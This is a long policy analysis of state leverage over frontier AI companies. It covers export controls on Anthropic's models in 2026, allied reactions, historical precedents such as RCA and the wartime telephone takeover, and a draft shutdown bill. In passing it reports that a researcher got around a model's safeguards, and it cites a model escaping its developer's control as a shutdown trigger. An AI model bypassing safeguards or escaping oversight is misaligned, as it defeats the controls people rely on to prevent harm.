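German diplomats sometimes used neutral countries' cables. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a proposal over an American diplomatic line for an alliance with Mexico against the United States. The line passed through Britain, where British code breakers read the message. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war. Britain probably gained far more from reading the message than it would have from blocking it.

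The cut-off also hurt Britain. Nicholas Lambert, another historian whom Farrell and Newman cite, describes a prewar British plan to use Britain's control over communications and trade to wreck its enemies' economies. Lambert argues that ministers retreated from the plan within weeks because it damaged British business and angered the United States. Other historians doubt that the plan was as central to British strategy as Lambert suggests.

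### When would a threat work?

Britain cut the cables to weaken an enemy and did not offer to restore them in exchange for anything. Leverage requires such an offer. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, accordingly defines the term by the "bargaining advantage" that a position in a network brings.

A simple condition captures most of what matters. Let *L* be the target's loss for each day without the service, *T* the number of days it needs to find a substitute, *p* the probability it assigns to the threat being carried out if it refuses, and *C* the cost to it of the concession. The target has a reason to give way if

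*p* × *L* × *T* > *C*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A threatens to cut country B off from an AI company unless B drops a tax that is worth $1 billion to B. B's hospitals, firms and public offices would lose $50 million a day and need 60 days to move to another supplier, so a cut-off would cost $3 billion. If B thinks there is an even chance that A will follow through, its expected loss is $1.5 billion, and it should drop the tax. At those odds, the threat works as long as B needs more than 40 days to switch suppliers.

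Now suppose the threat, or an earlier cut-off, frightens B into signing a contract with a second supplier and testing that supplier regularly. B can then switch in 15 days.

| | No preparation | Second supplier ready |
|---|---|---|
| Days to find a substitute | 60 | 15 |
| Loss if A cuts B off | $3 billion | $750 million |
| Expected loss at an even chance | $1.5 billion | $375 million |
| Cost of the concession | $1 billion | $1 billion |
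| Should B give way? | Yes | No |

With the second supplier ready, B should refuse even if it is certain that A will carry out the threat. If the preparations cost $200 million, B's total expected cost is $575 million, still much less than the tax is worth. A can therefore lose its leverage by using it once, and may lose some just by mentioning it. After Western governments discussed cutting Russia off from SWIFT in 2014, Russia built its own messaging system for domestic payments. When those governments disconnected several Russian banks in 2022, the banks could still send each other payment instructions.

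The condition is too favorable to A in some ways. It assumes that B recovers nothing until the last day. If B restored its services steadily over the 60 days, its loss would be half as large and the threat would fail from the start. B might also doubt that A would stop at one demand, in which case giving in would cost more than $1 billion. Carrying out the threat would also hurt A's own company, because customers in other countries would start looking for alternatives. The more A would lose this way, the less likely B is to believe the threat.

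### How long would it take to replace an American model?

The answer depends on whether the customer needs the best model available or only a good one. A software firm can often switch to another model within a day. A hospital that uses AI to read scans might need months, because it would have to test the replacement on its own patients' images and perhaps wait for a regulator's approval.

If the customer could no longer use any American model, it would probably turn to an open one, and many of the best open models are Chinese. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that China was roughly six months behind, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Both estimates cover capability across many tasks, and the gap could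 be much larger in a particular field.

With a six-month lag, the customer can switch immediately to an open model about as good as the best American one was six months ago. Its continuing loss is only the difference between the two models, which may be small for most office work. Cybersecurity is an exception, because attackers with a newer model than the defenders may find flaws in the defenders' software first, leaving the defenders at a disadvantage until open models catch up.

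A country that downloads an open model still needs chips to run it for millions of people. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the EU's plan to triple its data center capacity would take five to seven years. By the condition above, controlling computing capacity would give a government more lasting leverage than controlling any single model. The US government has moved in that direction. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule of November 16, 2026, that requires licenses for advanced chips going to any data center in the world that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The rule also adds five countries to the roughly 40 where all buyers of such chips need a license.

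These estimates suggest that control of one AI company gives a government little leverage over a country that can buy from its competitors. A threat that covered every leading American company and the chips would be much more serious. A merged American project of the kind Aschenbrenner expected would make such a threat easier to carry out.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of approved users. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards soon afterwards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it.

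Anthropic received the export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The directive required the company to get a license before any foreign national could use either model anywhere, including in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans lost access too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

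Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license if a product might reach a foreign military intelligence service. The department can impose that requirement on one company through a private "is informed" letter. The control on Mythos 5 was the first known American export control on a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review.

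Neither provision fit well. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), released by Rep. Liccardo's office, they also asked for the facts behind the military intelligence finding. The military intelligence regulation targets the intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. To apply it to a hospital in Canada, the department would have to argue that a customer anywhere might pass its access on.

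Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that the government had acted based on a phone call and said it had assessed the risk itself.

Reddie raises the more basic question of whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The model's weights stay on servers in the United States, and foreign users send questions and get answers. Export law has long covered downloaded software and technical knowledge shared with foreigners, but whether it covers the use of a program running on somebody else's computer is less clear. No court considered the question before the government withdrew the order.

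On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of American organizations and their foreign employees. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that in more than 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon described. Mythos 5 was still limited to selected American organizations.

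### What foreign governments made of it

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said this was what could happen with "overreliance on certain models". In Axios's account, he added that it was never a good idea to have only one option. A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Gabriel Attal, a candidate for the French presidency, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

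The practical damage was much smaller than the comparison suggests. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that Europeans could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about as capable as Fable, and that few European public services yet depended on American models. Fable had also been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone could have built an important system around it. Both *L* and *T* in the condition were therefore low. Cutting off every American model after five more years of adoption would be far more serious.

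European researchers disagreed about the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with the United States in building models like Mythos. He wanted Europe to secure access instead, through contracts tied to data center investments and backed by credible threats on trade, The Decoder reported.

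Röttger's proposal would probably reduce American leverage sooner than developing a European model good enough to replace the American ones, which might take many years. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral, the leading French developer, had "fallen far behind". Europe already has something to bargain with, since the chip industry depends on machines from the Netherlands and on suppliers in Germany. AI Frontiers adds that American AI companies are short of computing power. In May Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month to use its data center. A country that hosted a large share of an American company's computers would be harder to cut off, because the company would have a strong reason to lobby against the cutoff.

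It is too early to tell how far foreign governments will go. The European Commission published its plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology on June 3, before the order, so the order cannot have caused it. Nolan reports that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement to buy from European suppliers under that plan. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it would replace Palantir with a French company. That decision may also have been under way before the order.

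### Did Washington want something in return?

If the US government had been trying to extract a concession from another state in June, it would probably have told that state what it wanted, aimed the cut-off at that state, and restored access once the state complied. None of this seems to have happened.

The order treated allies and rivals alike. Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem and that Fable would go "back into general release" as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). When Lutnick lifted the controls, he listed promises by Anthropic but none by a foreign government. He wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity, according to his letter as quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s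 Fable, Mythos AI models*.

In late June, while the controls were in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group meant to secure supplies of chips and minerals. They may have joined partly to regain access to the models, but the only evidence for this is the timing, and Fable returned to countries outside the group on the same day as to members.

The public evidence therefore supports a security motive, although a private demand could have left no trace. Officials may also have wanted to stop Fable's release to everyone, Americans included, and used export controls because they had no other legal means. AI Frontiers considers this plausible. In either case, the government used its power over foreign customers to get concessions from Anthropic, which accepted closer supervision of its future models. Kessler told Congress in July that other companies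 now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not submit models for early testing.

### Access for allies after June

The US government has since become more selective about who gets the newest models. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies and organizations could use them, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of that report, includes a White House official's denial that the White House approves private companies' releases. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

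US allies are among those waiting for access. In early June the EU reached an agreement with Anthropic to give the EU's cybersecurity agency Mythos 5. In July a Commission spokesman was still hoping for more intensive talks about access, and said the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Axios describes the restrictions as part of a "transactional approach to alliances", in which the White House judges partners by how they help it win the AI race. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for trusted partners to help set the rules "rather than having something that gets imposed".

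Selective access is a better bargaining tool than the June 12 order was, because officials who can admit one country and keep another waiting can ask each for something in return. It is hard to know whether they have done so. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner 2026) noted that the administration had not published its framework for testing and releasing models, and that it was unclear whether the framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

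### Microsoft and G42

The clearest case of an AI connection winning a concession involved a promise of access. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. American officials had worried that G42's ties to China would give Chinese companies access to American technology. G42 had already sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and it agreed to remove equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers from its systems. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was closely involved in the negotiations.

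G42 had good reason to accept because it wanted large numbers of Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud software, and China could not supply anything comparable in quantity for years. *T* was therefore very long, while the concession mostly meant replacing equipment that G42 could buy elsewhere. Microsoft wanted the business, and the US government could hold up the deal because exporting the chips required a license. This gave the government leverage without owning Microsoft or having to give it orders.

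However, American officials had to keep trusting G42 after it received the chips. They could refuse to license further shipments, but would have found it hard to recover the chips it already had. Access to a model over the internet is easier to withdraw than chips, but easier to replace.

### A British laboratory with an American owner

Google DeepMind shows how two governments can have power over the same company. It started in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and its headquarters and many of its researchers are still there. Britain can regulate the London offices and review a future sale under its investment-screening law. But Google's managers in California control the budget, the computers and the release of models.

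The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, even those in the United States. A similar order to Google could prevent British researchers in London from using a model they had helped to build. The British government could protest, but it could not move the model to a British server without Google's help.

Such an order would also badly damage Google, which could hardly develop its next model without the London staff. Britain's best protection is probably that the laboratory's staff are so hard to replace. Britain would lose that protection if Google moved the most important work to California, so it has an interest in keeping the researchers as well as the building.

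### China's control over people and companies

China has used its power mainly to stop AI expertise from leaving. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company, for a reported $2 billion or more. Manus's founders had started it in China and then moved it to Singapore, but the Chinese government still claimed authority over the deal. The commerce ministry opened a review in January 2026. In March, the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April, China's planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

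Moving its headquarters did not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach, because its founders were Chinese citizens who might be in China when officials wanted to talk to them. The case resembles that of Nexperia, where the Dutch government controlled the head office and China controlled the factory.

China has also discouraged its leading AI researchers and executives from visiting the United States, as The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. They had in mind the case of Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018 at the request of the United States. China detained two Canadians days later, and all three went home in September 2021.

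China does not appear to have got anything from the United States in return for these restrictions on Manus and on travel. They protect knowledge that China already has and make it harder for Washington to gain leverage over Chinese researchers. But they may also lead ambitious founders to leave before their companies become important enough for officials to notice.

### On the eve of a war

To win a concession by threatening to cut off an AI company's customers, a government has to tell the other side what it will do. That gives the other side time to find another supplier, copy its data and warn its armed forces. A government that expects war soon may give up this leverage to keep the advantage of surprise. It may then cut the service without warning at the worst possible moment for the other side, as Britain did with the cables.

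The US government might also leave the service running, because an enemy's queries to an American model could reveal where its supplies were short or which ports its planners were asking about. A competent army would keep such questions off a foreign company's servers, but its contractors and the country's railway operators might be less careful. The intelligence agencies would then have a reason to oppose a cut-off that the generals wanted.

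If a government cut off another state's access to its companies' AI models, a prepared army would lose little, because it could keep copies of open models on its own computers. Those copies would gradually fall behind the newest models, but that would hardly matter in a war that lasted a month. The cut-off would mainly harm organizations that hadn't prepared, many of them hospitals and small firms. A government considering one would have to weigh harm to patients against a small military gain.

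War also changes the numbers in the condition. Losing AI for a day could do far more harm during an invasion, and a substitute that takes 15 days to arrive is useless if the fighting ends in 10. But the concession also becomes harder to make. A government might drop a tax to keep its software running, but it is unlikely to abandon a war it considers vital. The United States and its allies threatened Russia with severe sanctions before February 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine anyway.

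The other side may be able to retaliate. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. Within weeks the United States agreed to suspend for a year its new rule extending trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended the October controls. China's threat worked partly because building new mines and refineries takes years. Replacing an AI model would usually take much less time, so a government that used AI to start such an exchange could easily fare worse than the other side.

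The greatest danger may be that a cut-off makes war more likely. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and officials applied the freeze in a way that stopped oil sales. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States and had reserves for less than two years. Rather than withdraw the troops, many of its leaders concluded that Japan had to fight before the oil ran out, and it attacked Pearl Harbor that December. AI is easier to replace than oil was, but a state falling further behind every month might reason the same way.

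A rival could also mistake an ordinary safety measure for preparation for an attack. On the evening of Friday, June 12, the US government cut off foreign users without giving even Anthropic a detailed reason. This happened in peacetime, and foreign officials complained and waited. If American ships had been gathering near Taiwan that weekend, Chinese officials might have wondered whether the United States was denying them the model before a cyberattack, and they would have had very little time to find out. A government that has to withdraw a model during a crisis would be wise to tell its rivals why, even if doing so reveals something about the model's flaw.

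## What does state control do to competition and innovation?

A government loses leverage over other states if its AI companies fall behind, so it matters whether controlling them would make them worse. The answer depends on the kind of control. A government can buy a company's products (*state demand*), treat the company better than its competitors (*state favor*) or own its shares (*state ownership*). People often confuse these because they tend to occur together. If a company grows after winning a government contract, the work may have helped it grow, officials may have favored it in other ways, or it may have won the contract because it was already the best.

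### What police contracts did for Chinese AI firms

The best evidence on the effects of state demand comes from the facial-recognition industry, which the AI-tocracy study also covers. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines whether access to police data helped firms develop commercial products. A firm that works for the police can train an algorithm on street video and then adapt it for shops that want to track customers.

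A police contract also brings money, prestige and connections, so comparing firms with and without contracts would not isolate the effect of the data. The economists instead compared firms that had all won police contracts. The 387 firms in the data-rich group got their first contract from a place with an above-median number of modern surveillance cameras per person. The 532 in the data-poor group got theirs from a place with fewer cameras. The economists counted new software from official registrations and used a neural network to sort it by intended customer. The network's median accuracy was only 72%, but the results held when they kept only the products it classified with higher confidence.

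Three years after their first contract, the data-rich firms had gained about 1.9 more commercial products than the data-poor firms, an increase of 20.2% over the pre-contract level. They had also gained 2.9 more government products, so the extra police work had not crowded out commercial work.

Firms that won data-poor contracts also produced about 5.8 more commercial software products over the same three years. The total increase for data-rich firms was therefore about 7.7 products, and the additional data accounts for roughly a quarter of that. The 5.8 figure is a less reliable measure of the contracts' effect, because a firm may win its first contract when it is growing anyway.

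The data-rich firms were older and better funded, with an average of $35 million in capital, compared with $20 million for the other firms. This could have biased the comparison, but Beraja and colleagues measured each firm against its own past and found that the two groups had not been diverging before the contracts. Adjusting for age, funding and earlier output made little difference to the results.

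The study counts products but does not measure their value. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) adds that the gains were mostly in surveillance technology, and that Chinese agencies and companies had trouble sharing data in other fields. Still, other research supports the general finding. In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, Bombardini (2021) connects it to work on rich countries by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, who found that when governments spent more on research because of defense, companies also spent more of their own money on research.

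### Who gained when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, but Claude was on classified networks before their models were. On February 27, 2026, hours after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to put its models on those networks. By May, eight companies had agreements for classified use, including OpenAI and Google.

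The Pentagon would probably have signed some of these agreements anyway, since it wanted several suppliers. But the exclusion removed the leading competitor for the work. To see who gains from that, suppose three companies bid for one contract, and each needs $40 million to cover its costs. The Pentagon values company A's model at $100 million, B's at $90 million and C's at $70 million.

If all three can bid, B can cut its price to $40 million, which would leave the Pentagon $50 million better off. A can match that benefit at $50 million, so A wins. If the Pentagon excludes A, B only has to beat C, whose best offer would leave the Pentagon $30 million better off. B can match that benefit at $60 million.

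| | All three bid | A excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | A | B |
| Price | $50 million | $60 million |
| Pentagon's net benefit | $50 million | $30 million |
| A's profit | $10 million | Nothing |
| B's profit | Nothing | $20 million |

The Pentagon pays more for a worse model and loses twice as much as the company it excluded. The loss would be much smaller if C were nearly as good as B. If C were worth $89 million, competition from C would limit B's price to $41 million. So a government with many good suppliers can afford to exclude one, although it may misjudge how good the others are.

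The courts did not decide whether the exclusion was worth this loss. In the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, the majority left the balancing of competing risks to the president and the secretary of war, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

OpenAI's agreement also gives some evidence about whether developers would give up safeguards to avoid Anthropic's fate, as the former officials predicted. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, but OpenAI said it also kept limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, backed by the company's own technical safeguards. After public criticism, OpenAI added clearer language on surveillance within days. Critics doubted that limits tied so closely to existing law would restrain the Pentagon much. The prediction therefore looks too pessimistic about safeguards in general, but it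 may be right that suppliers would give up the freedom to set limits stricter than the law.

OpenAI gained from the exclusion, yet Sam Altman publicly opposed the supply chain designation, and some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court. They may have acted on principle, but they also had a practical reason to object. Officials who used this power against Anthropic in February could use it against another company after the next disagreement.

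### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. In April 2026 the company reported annualized revenue of more than $30 billion, up from $14 billion in February, so the agreement was at most about 0.3% of its business. The dispute may have won it customers, since Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the weekend of the dispute.

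Despite these figures, Anthropic may have been right to fear losing billions. Most of that projected loss came from the wider measures, which Judge Lin blocked within a month. Nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown if those measures had stayed in force.

The November stock market listing is better evidence about the narrower exclusion, because investors bought the shares after the D.C. Circuit had upheld that exclusion. They evidently thought a company could lose the Pentagon as a customer and remain extremely valuable. But the threat of exclusion is much more serious for young defense companies that earn most of their income from the Pentagon, and a government might want those companies to compete with the established ones.

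### The "national champions"

The government can also help companies sell abroad. On November 15, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (CNA, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*). The plan was meant to win foreign customers from Chinese companies such as Huawei (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*).

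The next day the Commerce Department selected 33 groups of companies for its export program. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies, several of which lead more than one group. This was probably the plan the Journal had described, though a Chinese report, ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, treats the list of champions as a separate plan.

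Each group of companies in the American AI Exports Program offers a package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications, which American officials will present to foreign buyers. The companies get introductions to foreign governments, faster export license reviews and priority for federal financing, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. The program does not guarantee sales or waive export license requirements.

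Faster licensing is worth more to companies that need more licenses. The Commerce Department announced the 33 groups on the same day as its rule extending chip licensing to five more countries. The rule made faster licensing more valuable to the selected groups, though there is no evidence that officials meant it to help them.

The program's rules will make it harder for some companies to take part. According to an analysis by the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, summarized in Infobae's *Estados Unidos nombrará “campeones nacionales” de la IA* (2026), at least 51% of the hardware's value had to be American-made, and the models had to come from companies with majority American ownership. The program also bars open Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, so a small company that built its product on one of them to save money would have to rebuild it to take part. The requirement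 to offer a complete package also favored companies with powerful partners, but the department planned to relax it from November 30 for groups formed around a particular deal.

A greater danger is that officials will use the program to reward companies that cooperate on other matters. The institute warned that the department had no clear scoring system and would have wide discretion. One of the official criteria is how well a proposal advances the policy goals of Trump's executive order, which is hard to measure. The department had received 78 applications by July and selected 33 groups in its first round. Without published scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the other 45 had weaker proposals or lacked political connections.

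It is too early to know whether the program will increase exports. Governments that worried about depending on American AI after the June order may see official backing as a promise of reliable supply, or as a reminder that the US government can cut off that supply.

### Do state-owned firms perform worse?

Private firms seem to perform better than state-owned ones on average, although the evidence comes mainly from industries very different from AI. *From State to Market* (2001), a survey of privatization research by William Megginson and Jeffry Netter, concluded that private firms were generally more efficient and profitable than comparable state-owned firms, and that firms usually improved after governments sold them. One study it discussed followed 61 companies in 18 countries. Their average profits rose from about 5.5% of sales before privatization to 8% afterwards, and on average they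 did not cut jobs.

Politicians may want a state-controlled company to protect jobs in a marginal district, and managers who expect a government rescue probably have less reason to control costs. The R Street Institute cites OECD reports that found political interference in state-owned firms and warned that politicians could use the firms for patronage.

Saul Estrin and Adeline Pelletier were more cautious in a 2018 review of privatization in developing countries. They found that private ownership does not automatically bring improvements, and that good results depend on regulation and on how the government carries out the sale. Selling a monopoly can simply transfer its monopoly profits to a private owner.

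Comparisons between state and private firms also suffer from *selection effects*, which occur when the two groups of firms already differed before any of them changed owners. Suppose a government owns ten firms. Five would earn 10% under any owner, and five would earn 2%. Investors will pay more for the first five, so the government sells those and keeps the rest. Private firms now earn 10% and state firms earn 2%, even though ownership had no effect on earnings.

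Comparing the same firm before and after a government sells its stake helps isolate the effect of state ownership, but the government may sell during an economic boom or clean up the company's finances beforehand. Similarly, if governments buy into struggling companies, state ownership will look bad at first, and may look very good later if those companies would have recovered anyway. The rise in Intel's share price since August 2025 is therefore poor evidence that the US government's stake helped the company.

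Profits are also an incomplete measure of innovation. Federico Munari and Maurizio Sobrero studied 35 European companies and found that they spent relatively less on research after privatization but produced more patents. A private owner may cut waste, or it may cut research whose benefits would go to other companies or arrive too late.

State ownership has sometimes helped to create a technology leader. In 1987 Taiwan's government provided nearly half the founding capital of TSMC, which now makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. Private investors had hesitated to finance such an expensive and uncertain project. The government let Morris Chang, the founder, run TSMC as a commercial company, and later sold most of its shares. TSMC is one success picked with hindsight, so it is little evidence of how often state ownership succeeds.

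### The telephone system under the Post Office

The United States briefly put a whole communications industry under government control during the First World War. With authority from Congress, President Woodrow Wilson took over the telephone and telegraph companies at midnight on July 31, 1918. He put them under Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who had long wanted the Post Office to own them. The fighting ended that November, but the government kept control until the end of July 1919.

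Private shareholders still owned the companies, and most of the managers stayed. The government promised AT&T, the dominant telephone company, enough money to keep paying its usual dividends. Burleson introduced a charge for new telephone connections and raised long-distance rates. In April 1919, telephone operators in New England went on strike for higher pay and stopped most of the region's service for several days. The government lost about $13 million on the wires, which the public covered.

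Clarence Mackay, who ran the Postal Telegraph company, fought the takeover, and in March 1919 Burleson removed him and other executives from control of its lines. AT&T cooperated and did much better. Before the war it had competed with independent telephone companies in many cities, and in 1913 it had promised the Justice Department to limit its purchases of competitors. The legal scholars Michael Janson and Christopher Yoo argue that Burleson then did more than AT&T's president to bring back monopoly. Burleson wanted a single national system like the postal service and encouraged competing companies to combine. In 1921 Congress made such mergers easier by letting regulators exempt them from antitrust law.

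AT&T was already much larger than its competitors before the government took control, so one year of that control cannot explain its dominance over the next six decades. One year is also too short to show much about innovation. But the takeover is a useful warning about competition, because officials who have to coordinate an industry may find one large company much easier to deal with than many small ones. Janson and Yoo also conclude that governments struggle to run industries that change quickly and need a lot of investment, which describes AI well.

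### How the Navy helped to create RCA

American Marconi, a subsidiary of a British company, was the leading radio company in the United States before World War I. The Navy took over its stations in 1917 and did not want the British to control American radio after the war. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress for a permanent government monopoly in radio, but Congress refused.

In early 1919 General Electric was negotiating to sell the Marconi companies its powerful new transmitters and exclusive rights to use them. Two naval officers, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, urged the company not to sell and to set up an American radio company instead. General Electric agreed and founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919. RCA took over American Marconi's business. The British owners had little choice, because the Navy controlled the stations and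 clearly did not intend to let them regain their old position.

The Navy secured American control of RCA without the government paying for it or taking shares. The company's charter limited foreigners to 20% of the stock and required its directors to be American citizens. Bullard attended board meetings as the government's representative, without a vote.

RCA then made agreements to share patents with General Electric, AT&T, Westinghouse and United Fruit, which used radio to direct its banana ships. These agreements solved a problem from before the war, when competing patents on the vacuum tube meant that no company could legally make the best version without another's permission. But the partners also divided the market among themselves, and other manufacturers could hardly build a modern radio without infringing their patents. In 1930 the Justice Department sued under antitrust law. A 1932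 settlement required General Electric and Westinghouse to give up their shares in RCA and ended the exclusive terms of the patent agreements.

The effects on innovation were mixed. RCA invested heavily in television and became one of the country's leading research companies. But it also had reason to protect its existing products, and its long dispute with Edwin Armstrong, the inventor of FM radio, is often cited as an example of this. The Navy wanted national ownership and could have pursued it without letting one group control the patents, an arrangement the government needed 13 years to undo.

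### What carries over to frontier AI

Government demand would probably help frontier AI companies less than it helped the Chinese firms, because the Pentagon is unlikely to let a company train a public chatbot on classified files. The companies can still learn from unusually difficult work, such as defending military networks. But they are short of computing power, so a large military order could take processors away from commercial research. The Chinese study found no such effect, but the firms it examined were making much cheaper products.

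State favor matters more in frontier AI than in an industry with thousands of firms because only a handful of companies can train the best models, so excluding one removes a large part of the competition. Favor can also make it cheaper to raise money. If a company borrows $50 billion and lenders charge it one percentage point less because they expect the government to back it, the company saves $500 million a year. That is five times the yearly value of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, and there would be no contract for competitors to challenge.

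Most of the proposals for AI involve minority stakes, so the evidence on state-owned firms applies less directly, though it does apply to political interference. A government may interfere less if it fears that researchers will leave. But researchers can leave only if another company has enough computing power to employ them, so a single national project would weaken this protection.

Equal stakes in every leading company would also give the government a reason to limit competition. A price war between OpenAI and Anthropic would help their customers but reduce the value of the government's shares in both. In the airline industry, where the same investment funds own shares in competing companies, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that this shared ownership made American fares 3% to 7% higher, though other economists dispute the result. A government can also use licensing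 to keep new competitors out of a market, which investment funds cannot do.

RCA's experience seems especially relevant to the export program, which also uses American ownership rules to serve national security. Those rules do not create a monopoly, since 19 companies lead the selected groups. They could still help create one if officials kept favoring the same few companies while the cost of training models drove others out. The government would then have to use antitrust law against companies it had promoted abroad and might partly own. A case as slow as the one against RCA could also come too late, because 13 years is more than three times as long as ChatGPT has existed.

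## Can rules and company structures limit state control?

Government control of an AI company can reduce competition and drive away skilled staff and foreign customers, so a government might accept limits on its power in advance. Congress could write these limits into law. Companies can choose directors who are hard to pressure and train models to refuse some requests, while other states can make themselves harder to cut off. Any of these measures might work in an ordinary year. It would be harder to restrain a president who expects a war within weeks and wants a company to stop serving a foreign hospital network or to remove its restrictions on military use.

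### A judge before a shutdown

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Like the company's June framework, it focuses on the largest developers. The bill would require them to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

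The draft also limits how the government may stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could do so, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The department would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

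Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm from leaving the model running. He thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, partly by keeping states from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Baker Botts observes that no incident the labs have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A judge could act before anyone was hurt, so the lack of such incidents doesn't settle whether the bar is too high. But officials would have to prove that the danger was imminent, and they might not be able to until somebody was already using the model to build a weapon.

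In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, AI policy writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a partial defense of the bill by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock argues that a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse an emergency shutdown power, so even someone who takes safety seriously might want a weaker one. Mowshowitz would rather let the government take a model down first and then give the company a quick challenge in court, which is close to the provisional orders in Anthropic's June framework.

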